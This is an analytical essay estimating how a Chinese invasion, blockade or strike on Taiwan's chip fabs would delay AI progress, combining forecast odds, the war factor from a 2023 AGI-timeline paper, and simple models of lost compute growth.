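The probabilities that Metaculus forecasters gave in July 2025 imply a risk that falls over time, from about 8 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027 to between 6 and 7 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029, and only about 3 per cent a year from 2030 to 2034. They gave a 20 per cent chance before 2028, whereas a constant yearly risk that matched their 41 per cent chance by 2035 would give 13 per cent.

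Forecasters may give a falling rate because they are uncertain how large the danger is, even if they don't expect it to pass. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 15 per cent. The average for the first year is 8 per cent. After ten years without a war, the lower figure is far more likely and the average falls to about 3.5 per cent, even though the true risk has stayed the same.

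There are also reasons to expect the real risk to change over time. The American officials' account implies a low risk in 2027 and a higher risk from 2028 if Taiwan's ruling party stays in power, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern on Metaculus. The *Dashboard* article puts the danger earlier. The blockade forecasts of November 2025, by contrast, imply a nearly constant risk of about 12 per cent a year until 2030 and 13 per cent a year for the next five years.

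A constant rate is good enough for a rough estimate over ten or fifteen years, because years of higher and lower risk partly cancel out. It is much less reliable for someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 or 2029, because the result depends on the risk in one or two particular years.

### Why the arrival date of AI matters

The longer AI takes to reach a milestone, the more time there is for a war to come first. If the chance of war is 3 per cent a year, someone who expects the milestone in four years should allow about an 11 per cent chance of war before then, while someone who expects it in sixteen years should allow about 39 per cent. Two forecasters who agree on the yearly risk of war can therefore need very different allowances for Taiwan.

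Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028, and the same rate gives only about a 5 per cent chance of war by then. But using the median alone underestimates the risk, because a late arrival leaves far more years in which a war could start. Brendan Halstead's forecast gave a 60 per cent chance that AI arrives by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. For simplicity, this calculation treats his forecast as a 60 per cent chance of arrival two years from now, 20 per cent five and a half years from now and 20 per cent fifteen years from now. The chances of war before those dates are 5.9, 15.4 and 36.7 per cent. The weighted average is 14 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the 20 per cent chance of the latest date.

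The choice of yearly risk matters just as much. At Manifold's 11 per cent a year, the chance of war over four years is 37 per cent, nearly the same as over sixteen years at 3 per cent. By January 2030, the chance of war is about 9 per cent if the yearly risk is 3 per cent, and about 30 per cent if it is 11 per cent. Those are close to the 10 and 30 per cent used earlier to adjust Halstead's forecast.

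### Does AI progress make war more likely?

So far the calculation treats war and AI as unrelated. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks a large American lead in AI would give China a reason to attack. In *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, he responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argues, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's capacity.

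For this to happen, China's leaders would have to foresee the advantage and act before American developers had the decisive system. A strike after that would achieve little, because the chips already installed would keep running. China would also have to accept the risk of retaliation. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might bomb Chinese fabs, particularly if China had bombed TSMC's. Losing those fabs would take away much of what China hoped to gain.

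The opposing argument, often called the "silicon shield", is that Taiwan's chips make war less likely. China buys products that contain them and would suffer if the fabs stopped. The United States needs them even more, which gives it a strong reason to defend the island. Thompson agrees that China's dependence on the chips discourages an attack. He wants to deepen it by selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC, while banning the sale of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. This policy would give China more compute, which is why Amodei called the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 a big mistake.

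The two arguments apply to different situations. Dependence on Taiwan's fabs deters China when China shares it, but the fabs become a tempting target when mostly the United States depends on them. American export controls and Huawei's separate supply chain both push towards the second situation. New fabs in Arizona would make Taiwan's a less valuable target, but would also give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan. For now they change little because, as Thompson notes, chips made there still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

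Forecasts have given this theory little support so far. AI advanced very quickly between mid-2025 and mid-2026, yet people on Metaculus and Polymarket lowered their estimates of an early invasion. The officials who explained China's caution to Reuters cited purges, elections and the lessons of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, not chips or AI. But Thompson describes what China would do about a decisive US lead, which does not yet exist, so the calm of 2026 is weak evidence about a year in which such a lead is close.

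Most of the forecasts also don't cover the event Thompson describes, a missile strike on the fabs with no attempt to take territory. Such a strike would not count as an invasion under Polymarket's rules, and it would put no troops on the main island. It would count as a blockade only if it also restricted traffic to the ports or airports. Of the questions in the table, only RAND's clearly includes such a strike, and it covered only the next six months.

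If Thompson is right, a forecaster should assign a higher risk of war to the last year or two before an AI milestone, whenever it comes. Suppose the yearly risk is 3 per cent for three years and rises to 10 per cent in the fourth, as AI nears the point of deciding the balance of power. The chance of war over the four years is then about 18 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if the risk stayed at 3 per cent a year. An earlier milestone would remove some of the lower-risk years but not the most dangerous one, so short timelines would reduce the chance of war before the milestone by less than a constant rate implies.

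## How did one forecast turn war risk into a probability of late AI?

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a 70 per cent chance that war will not delay advanced AI past 2043. They wrote it for an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised semiconductor companies, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK.

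The contest was about transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That is a much higher bar than an automated coder, because the AI must also do physical work. The forecast lists ten things that must go right and multiplies their estimated chances, each of which assumes that the earlier things went right.

| Condition | Chance, given the conditions above it |
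|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation causes no derailment | 70% |
| AI itself causes no delay | 90% |
| War causes no derailment | 70% |
| Pandemics cause no derailment | 90% |
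| Severe depressions cause no derailment | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

War has little effect on that headline result. The first five conditions bring the probability down to about 1 per cent, and without the war factor the total would be just under 0.6 per cent. The factor matters far more to someone optimistic about the technology. If they put the chance of AI arriving by the deadline at 60 per cent without a war, the same factor lowers it to 42 per cent.

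### How the authors got 70 per cent

The war factor comes from two estimates:

chance of no derailment = 1 − (0.40 × 0.75) = 0.70

The 40 per cent is the chance of a severe war by 2042. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it largely on published forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they list in tables. Over the nineteen and a half years from the paper's publication to the end of 2042, it works out to a yearly risk of about 2.6 per cent, slightly below the 3 to 5 per cent that seems reasonable today for an invasion of Taiwan alone. The 40 per cent figure is high because it covers two decades, not because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were unusually worried about war.

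The figure is also conditional on the world being on course for transformative AGI, and the forecast assumes that such a world is more prone to war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives a reason to doubt that this effect matters much for Taiwan, since a conflict could begin before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

The 75 per cent is the share of severe wars that would push AI's arrival past the end of 2042. It depends on how long a war would delay AI and how close to that date AI would otherwise have arrived.

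### Why an invasion would cut output for years

In this forecast, an invasion would drastically reduce TSMC's output of AI chips for many years, even if nobody bombs a fab, because a war can also cut off materials, power and staff.

Other manufacturers could not quickly fill the gap. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, Sanders listed the steps Nvidia would need to take to move production to Samsung. Nvidia would first have to bid for capacity, and Samsung would have to find out how far it could get out of existing contracts. Engineers from both companies would then adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern), start production and fix the early faults. Even then, Samsung would need new fabs to reach the volumes Nvidia had been getting from TSMC, and TSMC's other customers, such as Apple, would be competing for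 the same capacity.

Uncertainty about the war would slow construction of those fabs. A company that commits billions to a new fab stands to lose much of that money if the war ends and TSMC's output returns, and an escalation could threaten the new fab too. Sanders put the total delay at "a handful of years".

### Why a few years' delay is enough to miss the deadline

A delay of a few years would usually push AI past the 2043 deadline only if AI was otherwise going to arrive shortly before it. Sanders explained that the authors thought transformative AGI was so unlikely by 2043 that, if it did arrive in time, it would probably arrive close to the deadline.

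The chance that a war makes AI miss the deadline depends on how long the war delays AI and when AI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose that without a war, AI would be equally likely to arrive at any point in the last ten years before the deadline. A five-year delay would make it miss the deadline in half of cases, and a delay of seven and a half years would raise that to 75 per cent. If that window were the last five years instead, a delay of three years and nine months would be enough to reach 75 per cent.

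Sanders gave lower odds in the discussion. He said that if AI was likely to come in the last five or ten years before the deadline, losing TSMC might have a 50/50 chance of making it late. Using 50 per cent instead of the published 75 would raise the war factor from 70 to 80 per cent. The published figure may be higher because it covers every kind of severe war, including one that spread far beyond Taiwan, which could do more damage than the loss of TSMC.

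The forecast gives a 90 per cent chance that war will not derail AI by 2100, even though the later date leaves far more time for a war to start. A war in the 2030s could delay AI by a decade and still leave it plenty of time to arrive before the end of the century.

This makes the factor hard to reuse in an AI timeline that gives a probability for each date. A war that delays AI from 2042 to 2044 counts as a derailment, but one that delays it from 2030 to 2040 doesn't.

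### Multiplying probabilities that depend on each other

Some readers objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent, and the ten conditions clearly aren't. Cheap running costs and large-scale chip production, for example, tend to go together. But multiplication also works for dependent events if each probability takes account of the earlier ones:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

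Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this and said that their estimate for chip production would have been much lower on its own. But such estimates are hard to make. By the eighth condition, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which seven surprising things have already happened, and judge the risk of war in that world. Anyone who relies too much on present conditions will make the later probabilities too low, and the errors multiply. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework of ten factors is almost bound to give a low answer, but thought they had avoided the mistake.

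One commenter pointed out that the 30 per cent chance of derailment probably didn't account for the fifth condition, which assumes that chip production has expanded massively. The commenter thought Taiwan would then be far less important, so 30 per cent seemed reasonable if production stayed concentrated there, but not if it was on course for such an expansion. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the forecast's odds of derailment might be too high because they were "too anchored to today's distribution of production".

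He may have conceded too much. AI chip production has expanded rapidly since 2024, but mostly in Taiwan, so today's distribution of production is a good guide for a war in the next few years. The objection is stronger for a war in the late 2030s, when new fabs elsewhere could make up a large share of production. If that happened in half of the possible futures, and a war in those futures had a 25 per cent chance of causing a missed deadline instead of 75, the average chance would be 50 per cent and the war factor would be 80 per cent.

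The same commenter thought the forecast had the order of events wrong. If the first five conditions have only a 1 per cent chance of being met before 2043, then if they are met by then, it will probably be just before 2043, which leaves almost no time for a war afterwards. Sanders replied that the first five factors give the chance of success if nothing derails it, and the war factor gives the chance that a war at any time before 2043 prevents it. This answers the point about timing, but it weakens the case for raising the risk of war because of AI, since advanced AI in the late 2030s can't cause a war in 2028, though the expectation of it might.

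Another critic thought that delays should be added up instead of multiplied as probabilities, because several things can go wrong and AI can still arrive in time. This seems right, and it can change the answer in either direction. A three-year delay from war and a two-year delay from a depression might each be harmless alone but miss the deadline together. On the other hand, a war over Taiwan could well cause a depression, and counting both as separate derailments would then exaggerate the risk. (The authors said they had tried to estimate each derailment on the assumption that the others did not occur. Since the depression factor is 95 per cent, any double counting there is small.)

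### Could Samsung or Intel take over?

One reader thought the paper gave TSMC too much importance. Samsung had begun making chips labelled 3 nanometres before TSMC did, although reportedly with many defects. The reader judged Samsung to be about one generation behind TSMC, and Intel about two. Nvidia had also recently used Samsung for its leading gaming graphics chips, although TSMC already made its main data-centre chips.

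Sanders answered that losing TSMC would delay transformative AGI rather than rule it out, and that the length of the delay would depend on when the loss happened. If it had happened in 2023, Apple would probably have outbid Nvidia for Samsung's capacity, because Apple was making about $10 billion in profit a month and needed chips to keep doing so. By 2035, Nvidia might be the world's largest chip designer and already be using Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's. It could then outbid anyone but would find little unused capacity to buy.

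The second case is also relevant to the reader's objection about expansion. A larger industry with more fabs outside Taiwan would lose a smaller share of its output in a war, but would not necessarily have spare capacity to replace what it lost. The objection is weaker for finished AI chips than for fabrication, because TSMC's packaging is harder to replace than its fabs.

### No room for a war that speeds AI up

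All five derailment factors can only lower the result. Several readers pointed out that a war might also start a race to build AI, which the method cannot account for. One reader guessed a 20 per cent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, with higher odds for an early war and almost none for a war in 2041.

The commenter who had raised the problem of expanded production added three events that could put AI back on schedule: an international race, an investment boom, and an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing breakthroughs. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent, and the overall forecast rises from 0.4 to 14.2 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, the forecast is still about 3 per cent. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given these possibilities an explicit probability,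 and that it was very reasonable to include one.

The effect is so large because the paper's starting probability is so low. Suppose that 5 per cent of severe wars bring AI forward from after the deadline to before it. By the paper's figures, AI would miss the deadline 99 per cent of the time without a war, so this adds 0.99 × 0.40 × 0.05, or about 2 percentage points, which is five times the whole forecast. For someone who starts at 60 per cent, the same assumption adds 0.8 points, while the risk of delay subtracts 18. The commenter also admitted that if the starting chance really is 1 per cent, AI misses the deadline by decades in most futures, and a race would seldom make up that much time. Leaving out wars that speed up AI is therefore a serious problem for the 0.4 per cent headline but a minor one for the war factor, at least for a war that cuts off the chips a race would need.

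### The war factor with a nearer arrival date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who think AGI is five to ten years away to substantially lower the odds of derailment. Many forecasters now expect AGI that soon, and some expect an automated coder by 2028. AI has progressed much faster since 2023 than one would expect if advanced AI were to arrive only shortly before 2043.

The paper's standard for transformative AGI is more demanding than an automated coder, which leaves some room for a later date. An automated coder can't do physical work such as repairing a roof, and AI that did nearly all human work would need cheap robots and far more chips than automating one company's coding would. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and transformative AGI only in the late 2030s. But the paper's critics expected automated research to speed up the remaining steps, and the earlier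 that research is automated, the harder it is to defend a late date for transformative AGI.

Keeping the 2042 deadline while moving AI's arrival to 2030 makes the war factor almost meaningless. Only a war that delayed AI by more than twelve years would count, so the factor would be close to 100 per cent even if a war was likely to cost five years. It is more useful to move the deadline too. This table keeps the authors' 75 per cent and counts from the end of 2026:

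| Yearly risk of severe war | No derailment by end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (the paper's 40% by 2042) | 93% | 83% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 70% | 58% |
| 11% (Manifold's odds of an invasion) | 72% | 48% | 37% |

Ten years of exposure at an annual risk of 5 per cent is enough to produce the forecast's original 70 per cent, and four years at Manifold's 11 per cent is nearly enough.

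The figures for 2030 are probably still too pessimistic, because using 75 per cent means assuming that AI would arrive only shortly before the deadline. A forecaster who expects AI in 2028 has two years to absorb a delay, and a war in 2029 would come too late to cause one. With Sanders's 50 per cent instead, the factor for 2030 is about 95 per cent at the paper's yearly risk and 91 per cent at 5 per cent a year. Those factors would reduce a 60 per cent chance of AI by the end of 2030 to between 54 and 57 per cent, whereas the paper's own factor would reduce it to 42 per cent.

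## Does losing the fabs cost a step of compute or years of growth?

To estimate how much a war over Taiwan would delay AI, a forecaster first has to estimate how far behind schedule compute would be. A two-year halt in deliveries of AI chips could leave the world's compute anywhere from a few weeks to more than four years behind. The delay depends less on the chips lost during the halt than on how new supply recovers afterwards. If new supply returns to the level it would have reached without the halt, the result is a level drop, meaning the world has less compute than expected but the gap soon becomes small relative to the total. If new supply resumes growing from where it stopped, the world has lost years of growth, and compute reaches every later level that many years late.

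### A simple model

The model needs one equation, which gives the stock of AI chips at the end of each year:

installed stock = last year's stock − retired chips + new supply

Suppose that no chips are retired and that the stock of chips triples every year, roughly as it did in 2025. A stock of 1 then grows to 3, 9, 27 and 81 over four years, with new supply of 2, 6, 18 and 54. Now suppose that no new chips arrive worldwide for the first two years. The table shows the stock at the end of each year, depending on what happens when deliveries resume.

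| New supply after the halt | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Behind schedule after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | – |
| Returns to its old path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 73 | 5 weeks |
| Resumes from where it stopped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 years |
| Resumes from where it stopped, but only doubles each year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2.2 years |
| Restarts at a tenth of where it stopped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 years |

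The halt always removes 8 units of compute, the 2 that would have arrived in the first year and the 6 in the second. At the end of year two, that is most of the 9 units developers had expected to have. If supply then returns to its old path, the world never makes up the loss, but by the end of year four it is only about a tenth of the expected 81 units.

If supply resumes from where it stopped, it adds 2 units in year three and 6 in year four. The stock reaches 9 at the end of year four instead of year two, and it stays two years behind for good.

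In the last two rows, the delay grows over time. If supply restarts at a tenth of its level before the halt, the delay eventually levels off at about 4.1 years, two from the halt and the rest from the tenfold cut. If supply only doubles each year, the delay never levels off, and in the long run compute falls more than four months further behind each year.

Even so, the stock grows in every row once deliveries resume. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the similar point that the stock could still grow for years if spending on compute stopped rising. A growing stock therefore isn't a sign that compute is catching up.

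The model also leaves out the time it takes to install chips. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Working compute would therefore keep growing for some months after deliveries stopped and take equally long to start growing again after they resumed, so the halt would start later but be no shorter.

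### Turning a shortfall into a delay

Any shortfall in compute can be converted into time. Call the yearly growth factor g, and let F be the shortfall factor, which is the expected stock divided by the actual stock. Compute that is d years behind schedule is short by d years of growth, so F = g^d. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

delay in years = log F / log g

In the example, the stock triples each year, so a stock of 9 instead of 81 is a ninefold shortfall and a delay of two years. A stock of 73 instead of 81 is a shortfall by a factor of 1.11 and a delay of 0.095 years, or about five weeks. If compute stayed at half its expected level year after year, it would be 0.63 years behind (log 2 / log 3).

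The same shortfall costs more time when compute grows more slowly:

| Yearly growth of compute | 10 per cent short | Half the expected level | A tenth of the expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 weeks | 0.63 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6 weeks | 0.76 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.25-fold | 7 weeks | 0.85 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.25-fold | 25 weeks | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |

The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of new supply since 2024, and 2.25-fold is the growth that AI 2027 assumes for the world's stock. The forecasters behind Europe 2031 expect growth to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. (The stock and new supply needn't grow at the same rate in any one year. In 2025 the stock tripled while new supply grew 2.7-fold. But if the growth of new supply holds steady, the growth of the stock settles at the same rate.)

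Economists similarly convert losses from natural disasters into years of growth. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, studied about 6,700 tropical cyclones and found that a storm at the 90th percentile of severity leaves income per person 7.4 per cent lower two decades later than it would otherwise have been, which undoes 3.7 years of average development. If compute triples every year, a 7.4 per cent shortfall in compute equals less than four weeks of growth.

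Fast growth also makes a level drop mild. If compute grew only 1.25-fold a year and new supply returned fully to its old path after a two-year halt, the stock would still be 14 months behind at the end of year four, because the missing chips would remain a large part of the total for much longer than under fast growth. A forecaster who expects growth to slow around 2030 should therefore worry more about a level drop in the 2030s than about one today.

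The delay also depends on how much compute an AI milestone needs. Suppose again that the stock triples each year and that supply returns to its old path after two years. A milestone that needs a stock of 3, due at the end of year one, comes about 14 months late. One that needs 9 comes seven months late, and one that needs 27 about three months late. Someone who expects advanced AI within a year or two of the halt should therefore take little comfort from a full recovery of the fabs, because much of the delay will already have happened. (These are delays in compute, and AI itself might slip by less.)

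### Retirements

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimate of the stock, since retirements matter little while sales grow so fast. In the example, the last two years of shipments make up eight ninths of the stock. But during a halt, no new chips would replace the ones that fail.

Suppose a tenth of the stock retires each year. New supply then has to be slightly larger to keep the stock tripling, at 2.1 units in the first year instead of 2. A two-year halt shrinks the stock from 1 to 0.81, which is 2.2 years behind schedule. If supply then returns to its old path, the stock is only four weeks behind at the end of year four. That delay is slightly shorter than it would be without retirements, because some of the missing chips would have been retired by then anyway. If supply instead resumes from where it stopped, the delay is still about two years.

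A fixed lifespan makes more difference if the halt is long. Suppose every chip lasts exactly four years. If a stock that has been tripling every year stops receiving new chips, 97.5 per cent of it is left after one year, 90 per cent after two, 67.5 per cent after three and none after four. Most of the chips were made in the year before the halt, so they reach the end of their lives during the fourth year.

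That is too pessimistic as a prediction, because chips don't all fail at the same age, and owners who would normally replace old chips to save electricity have good reason to keep them running in a shortage. But retirements could still make a four-year halt much more than twice as harmful as a two-year one.

### Can the industry keep growing during a halt?

In the example, new supply was two thirds of a unit in the last year before the halt. Returning to the old path would require 18 units of new supply in year three, 27 times as much. This can happen only if companies spend the halt designing better chips and building all the factory capacity they would have built without it.

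Some of this work would continue during a blockade. Nvidia could still design chips in California, although the best designs also need TSMC's newer processes. In AI 2027, compute grows because chips get 1.35 times better each year and factories make 1.65 times as many as the year before. The increase in chip numbers accounts for about five eighths of that growth in logarithmic terms. If better designs arrived on schedule but output stopped expanding for two years, compute would therefore end up about 15 months behind instead of 24. If output kept expanding but chips stopped improving, the delay would be about nine months.

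ASML and other toolmakers outside Taiwan could also keep building machines. Epoch AI estimates that chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and that upgrading a fab takes about two years in all, including installation and reducing defects. Machines stored during a blockade would therefore still need six to twelve months to reach full output. Fab buildings would be a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years from the decision to build it, so any that companies failed to start during the halt would be missing for years afterwards.

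After a blockade, AI companies could catch up partly by outbidding phone makers and other customers for TSMC's processor dies, even if the fabs had not grown. This would work less well for advanced packaging, where AI companies have few other customers to outbid.

#### Would the orders keep coming?

Toolmakers and memory makers would expand during the halt only if they expected to have customers. The problem is clearest for high-bandwidth memory, because its makers depend on TSMC to join it to processors. SK Hynix would have little reason to add production lines for a product few customers could use.

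*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives some reason to doubt that an industry catches up after an interruption. The group searched several hundred graphs for technologies that outside events had paused and that then grew unusually fast until they were back on trend. It found only one close match, the land speed record. Progress on the record stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, but engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

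Jet engines kept improving because racing cars were a negligible part of their market. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPUs, so AI Impacts expects chip progress to slow if AI development pauses. It concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace, or a slower one, than catch up.

But AI Impacts was mainly considering a government ban on AI development, which would discourage investors and drive talented people into other fields. A blockade would make chips scarce while developers still wanted them. Prices would rise, and Samsung, Intel and several governments would have strong reasons to order more chipmaking tools. The evidence is therefore less relevant to a blockade, though a world recession could leave everyone with less to spend.

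Hsiang and Jina's findings also count against assuming a full recovery. They describe four paths economists have proposed for income after a disaster: it might grow faster than before because rebuilding stimulates the economy, end up higher because modern equipment replaces old, fall and then return to its trend, or stay below the trend permanently. The cyclone data fit only the last path, since growth was slightly lower for about fifteen years after each storm, and national incomes had therefore not recovered within twenty years in either rich or poor countries.

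Chipmaking grows much faster than a national economy, and its customers will pay a great deal for more output. Both differences make recovery more likely. Capacity could even end up higher than it would have been without the crisis, if governments subsidised new fabs during a long blockade and Taiwan's fabs then reopened undamaged. But the cyclone study is a reason not to assume a return to trend.

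#### Skills

Chipmakers get better with practice, which they can't get from an idle fab. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used industry data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of about 22 per cent. By the usual definition, this means that the cost of a chip falls by about 22 per cent each time a company's total past output doubles. At that rate, a company with a tenth of TSMC's experience would have costs about 2.3 times as high as TSMC's if it could learn only from its own production.

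In practice, it could also learn from others. Goldberg and colleagues found that experience in one country also lowers costs in others. They suggest that chip designers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge between the manufacturers they work with. If so, Nvidia and ASML would still have some of what TSMC had learned if its fabs were lost. But companies share knowledge voluntarily and can withhold their best technology. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

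### Which path fits which event?

#### A quarantine

A quarantine that lets goods through would hardly interrupt new supply, and any loss would probably be a small, one-time drop in the stock of compute. Suppose a quarantine halved chip deliveries for six months, after which they returned to their old path. If the stock would otherwise triple each year, it would be 11 weeks behind schedule at the end of the six months, but only two weeks behind two years after the quarantine began.

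If China stopped chips from leaving but let fuel and materials in, the effect could be even smaller. The fabs could keep running, and TSMC could ship the accumulated chips later. Developers would get them late, but their stock of chips would then return to its old path.

Cutting off Taiwan's fuel would be more serious. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes how China might put pressure on Taiwan's energy imports without starting a war. Taiwan imports about 98 per cent of its energy. Almost half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas and another 30 per cent from coal. It can store only a few weeks' supply of the gas and a few months' supply of coal. According to Fox News, the report estimates that an "energy quarantine" could halve the island's power generation within weeks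 and force its leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers.

Halving the electricity supply need not halve chip production. After war in the Middle East shut down Qatar's gas exports and removed about a fifth of the world's supply, Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) predicted that Taiwan's authorities would at first protect the fabs and let households and less valuable industries bear the shortage, as they have done before. AI chip deliveries have continued to grow since then. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips, measured by compute, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But that shortage was much milder than the one Taiwan would face if China turned back fuel ships.

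#### A blockade

A blockade could stop all chip production while leaving the fabs intact. CSIS's *Lights Out?* describes 26 war games in which China's actions ranged from coast-guard searches to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), CSIS found that electricity production might fall to 20 per cent of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking.

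Each game covered 20 weeks. If a blockade stopped new supply for that long and it then returned to its old path, compute would be nine weeks behind a year after the blockade began and three weeks behind after two years. If supply instead resumed from where it stopped, the delay would be the full 20 weeks. Time to restart the fabs would add to both figures, perhaps by months. For a short blockade, then, the choice between the two paths changes the answer by months at most. (Twenty weeks is the length of the games, not a forecast of how long a blockade would last.)

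The choice matters much more for a blockade of a year or longer. TSMC could not install new tools on the island during that time, and some of its engineers might leave. A complete return to the old path seems unlikely because too much of the growth was planned for Taiwan. The better assumption is somewhere between a one-time drop in compute and lost years of growth, and closer to lost years the longer the blockade lasts.

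CSIS also warns that a blockade creates pressure to escalate, which would be hard to contain and could lead to a large war. A forecaster should therefore assign some probability to a blockade ending with ruined fabs.

#### Destroyed fabs

If the fabs were destroyed, supply would restart elsewhere from a much lower level. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that a few people have. Its author doubts that China could win their cooperation or recreate that talent after a war. Rebuilding the factories would therefore restore only part of what made them productive.

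Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab would still be working, so new supply would not fall to zero. If it fell at once to a tenth of its expected level and then tripled each year as before, a stock that started at 1 would grow to 1.2, 1.8, 3.6 and 9 over the next four years. It would then be two years behind, the same as if deliveries had stopped for two years and resumed from where they left off.

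The forum simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI* makes an assumption of this kind. In it, an invasion leaves the United States and China with only their domestically made chips, together a tenth or less of the former market. New supply to American AI companies falls to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its previous level, then grows again at the old rate. The simulation applies this to the fictional company OpenBrain, whose compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. By the delay formula, such a cut would eventually put OpenBrain 2.0 to 2.4 years behind.

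In the simulation, OpenBrain receives its rivals' compute from the American government, which multiplies OpenBrain's stock and new supply by 2.5. This reduces the company's eventual delay to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, although the United States as a whole has no more chips than before.

It is doubtful that a company formed by such a merger could keep growing at the old rate. In AI 2027, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year because the world's compute grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. A company that had already absorbed its rivals would have less room to increase its share. It could still take compute from other uses for a while, because the five best-equipped frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the world's. At 2.25-fold a year, it would fall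 a further four months behind the 3.4-fold trend every year.

On the other hand, output could grow faster than before if governments and companies everywhere rushed to build fabs. The eventual shortfall in compute would then depend on the replacement time, which is how long production elsewhere takes to match what the world lost. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites estimates ranging from 20 months, for rivals to catch up with TSMC, to about 15 years of severely reduced output.

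Anyone who uses such an estimate needs to know whether it refers to the amount Taiwan made before the war or the amount it would have been making by the time the replacement is ready. If production would have tripled every year, the second amount is 27 times the first after three years. A forecaster who reads "replaced in three years" as a return to the prewar growth trend will expect the gap to close quickly, when the estimate may mean that compute stays three years behind that trend.

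## How far would the chips already installed carry AI development?

If deliveries of new AI chips stopped, a leading AI company could probably keep its research compute growing at the usual rate for six months to a year by taking chips from other uses. This could extend to almost a year and a half if its main rivals gave up their chips and everyone stopped serving customers. After that, its research compute would stop growing. Installed chips would break down fairly slowly, so a long halt would do harm mainly by preventing growth.

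### The size and age of the stock

Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 4.5 million of them in the last quarter, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. New supply has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

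At 2.5-fold growth, sales during 2026 would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. About 42 million of those would be running if installation takes three months. These figures are rough because most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Two other estimates suggest the total is about right or somewhat low. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, almost the same as the growth from 20 to 53 million. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that in July more than 60 large data centres, running or under construction, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of deployed compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, compared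 with about 33 million sold by mid-year on the trend used here. The 12 million may include some capacity still under construction.

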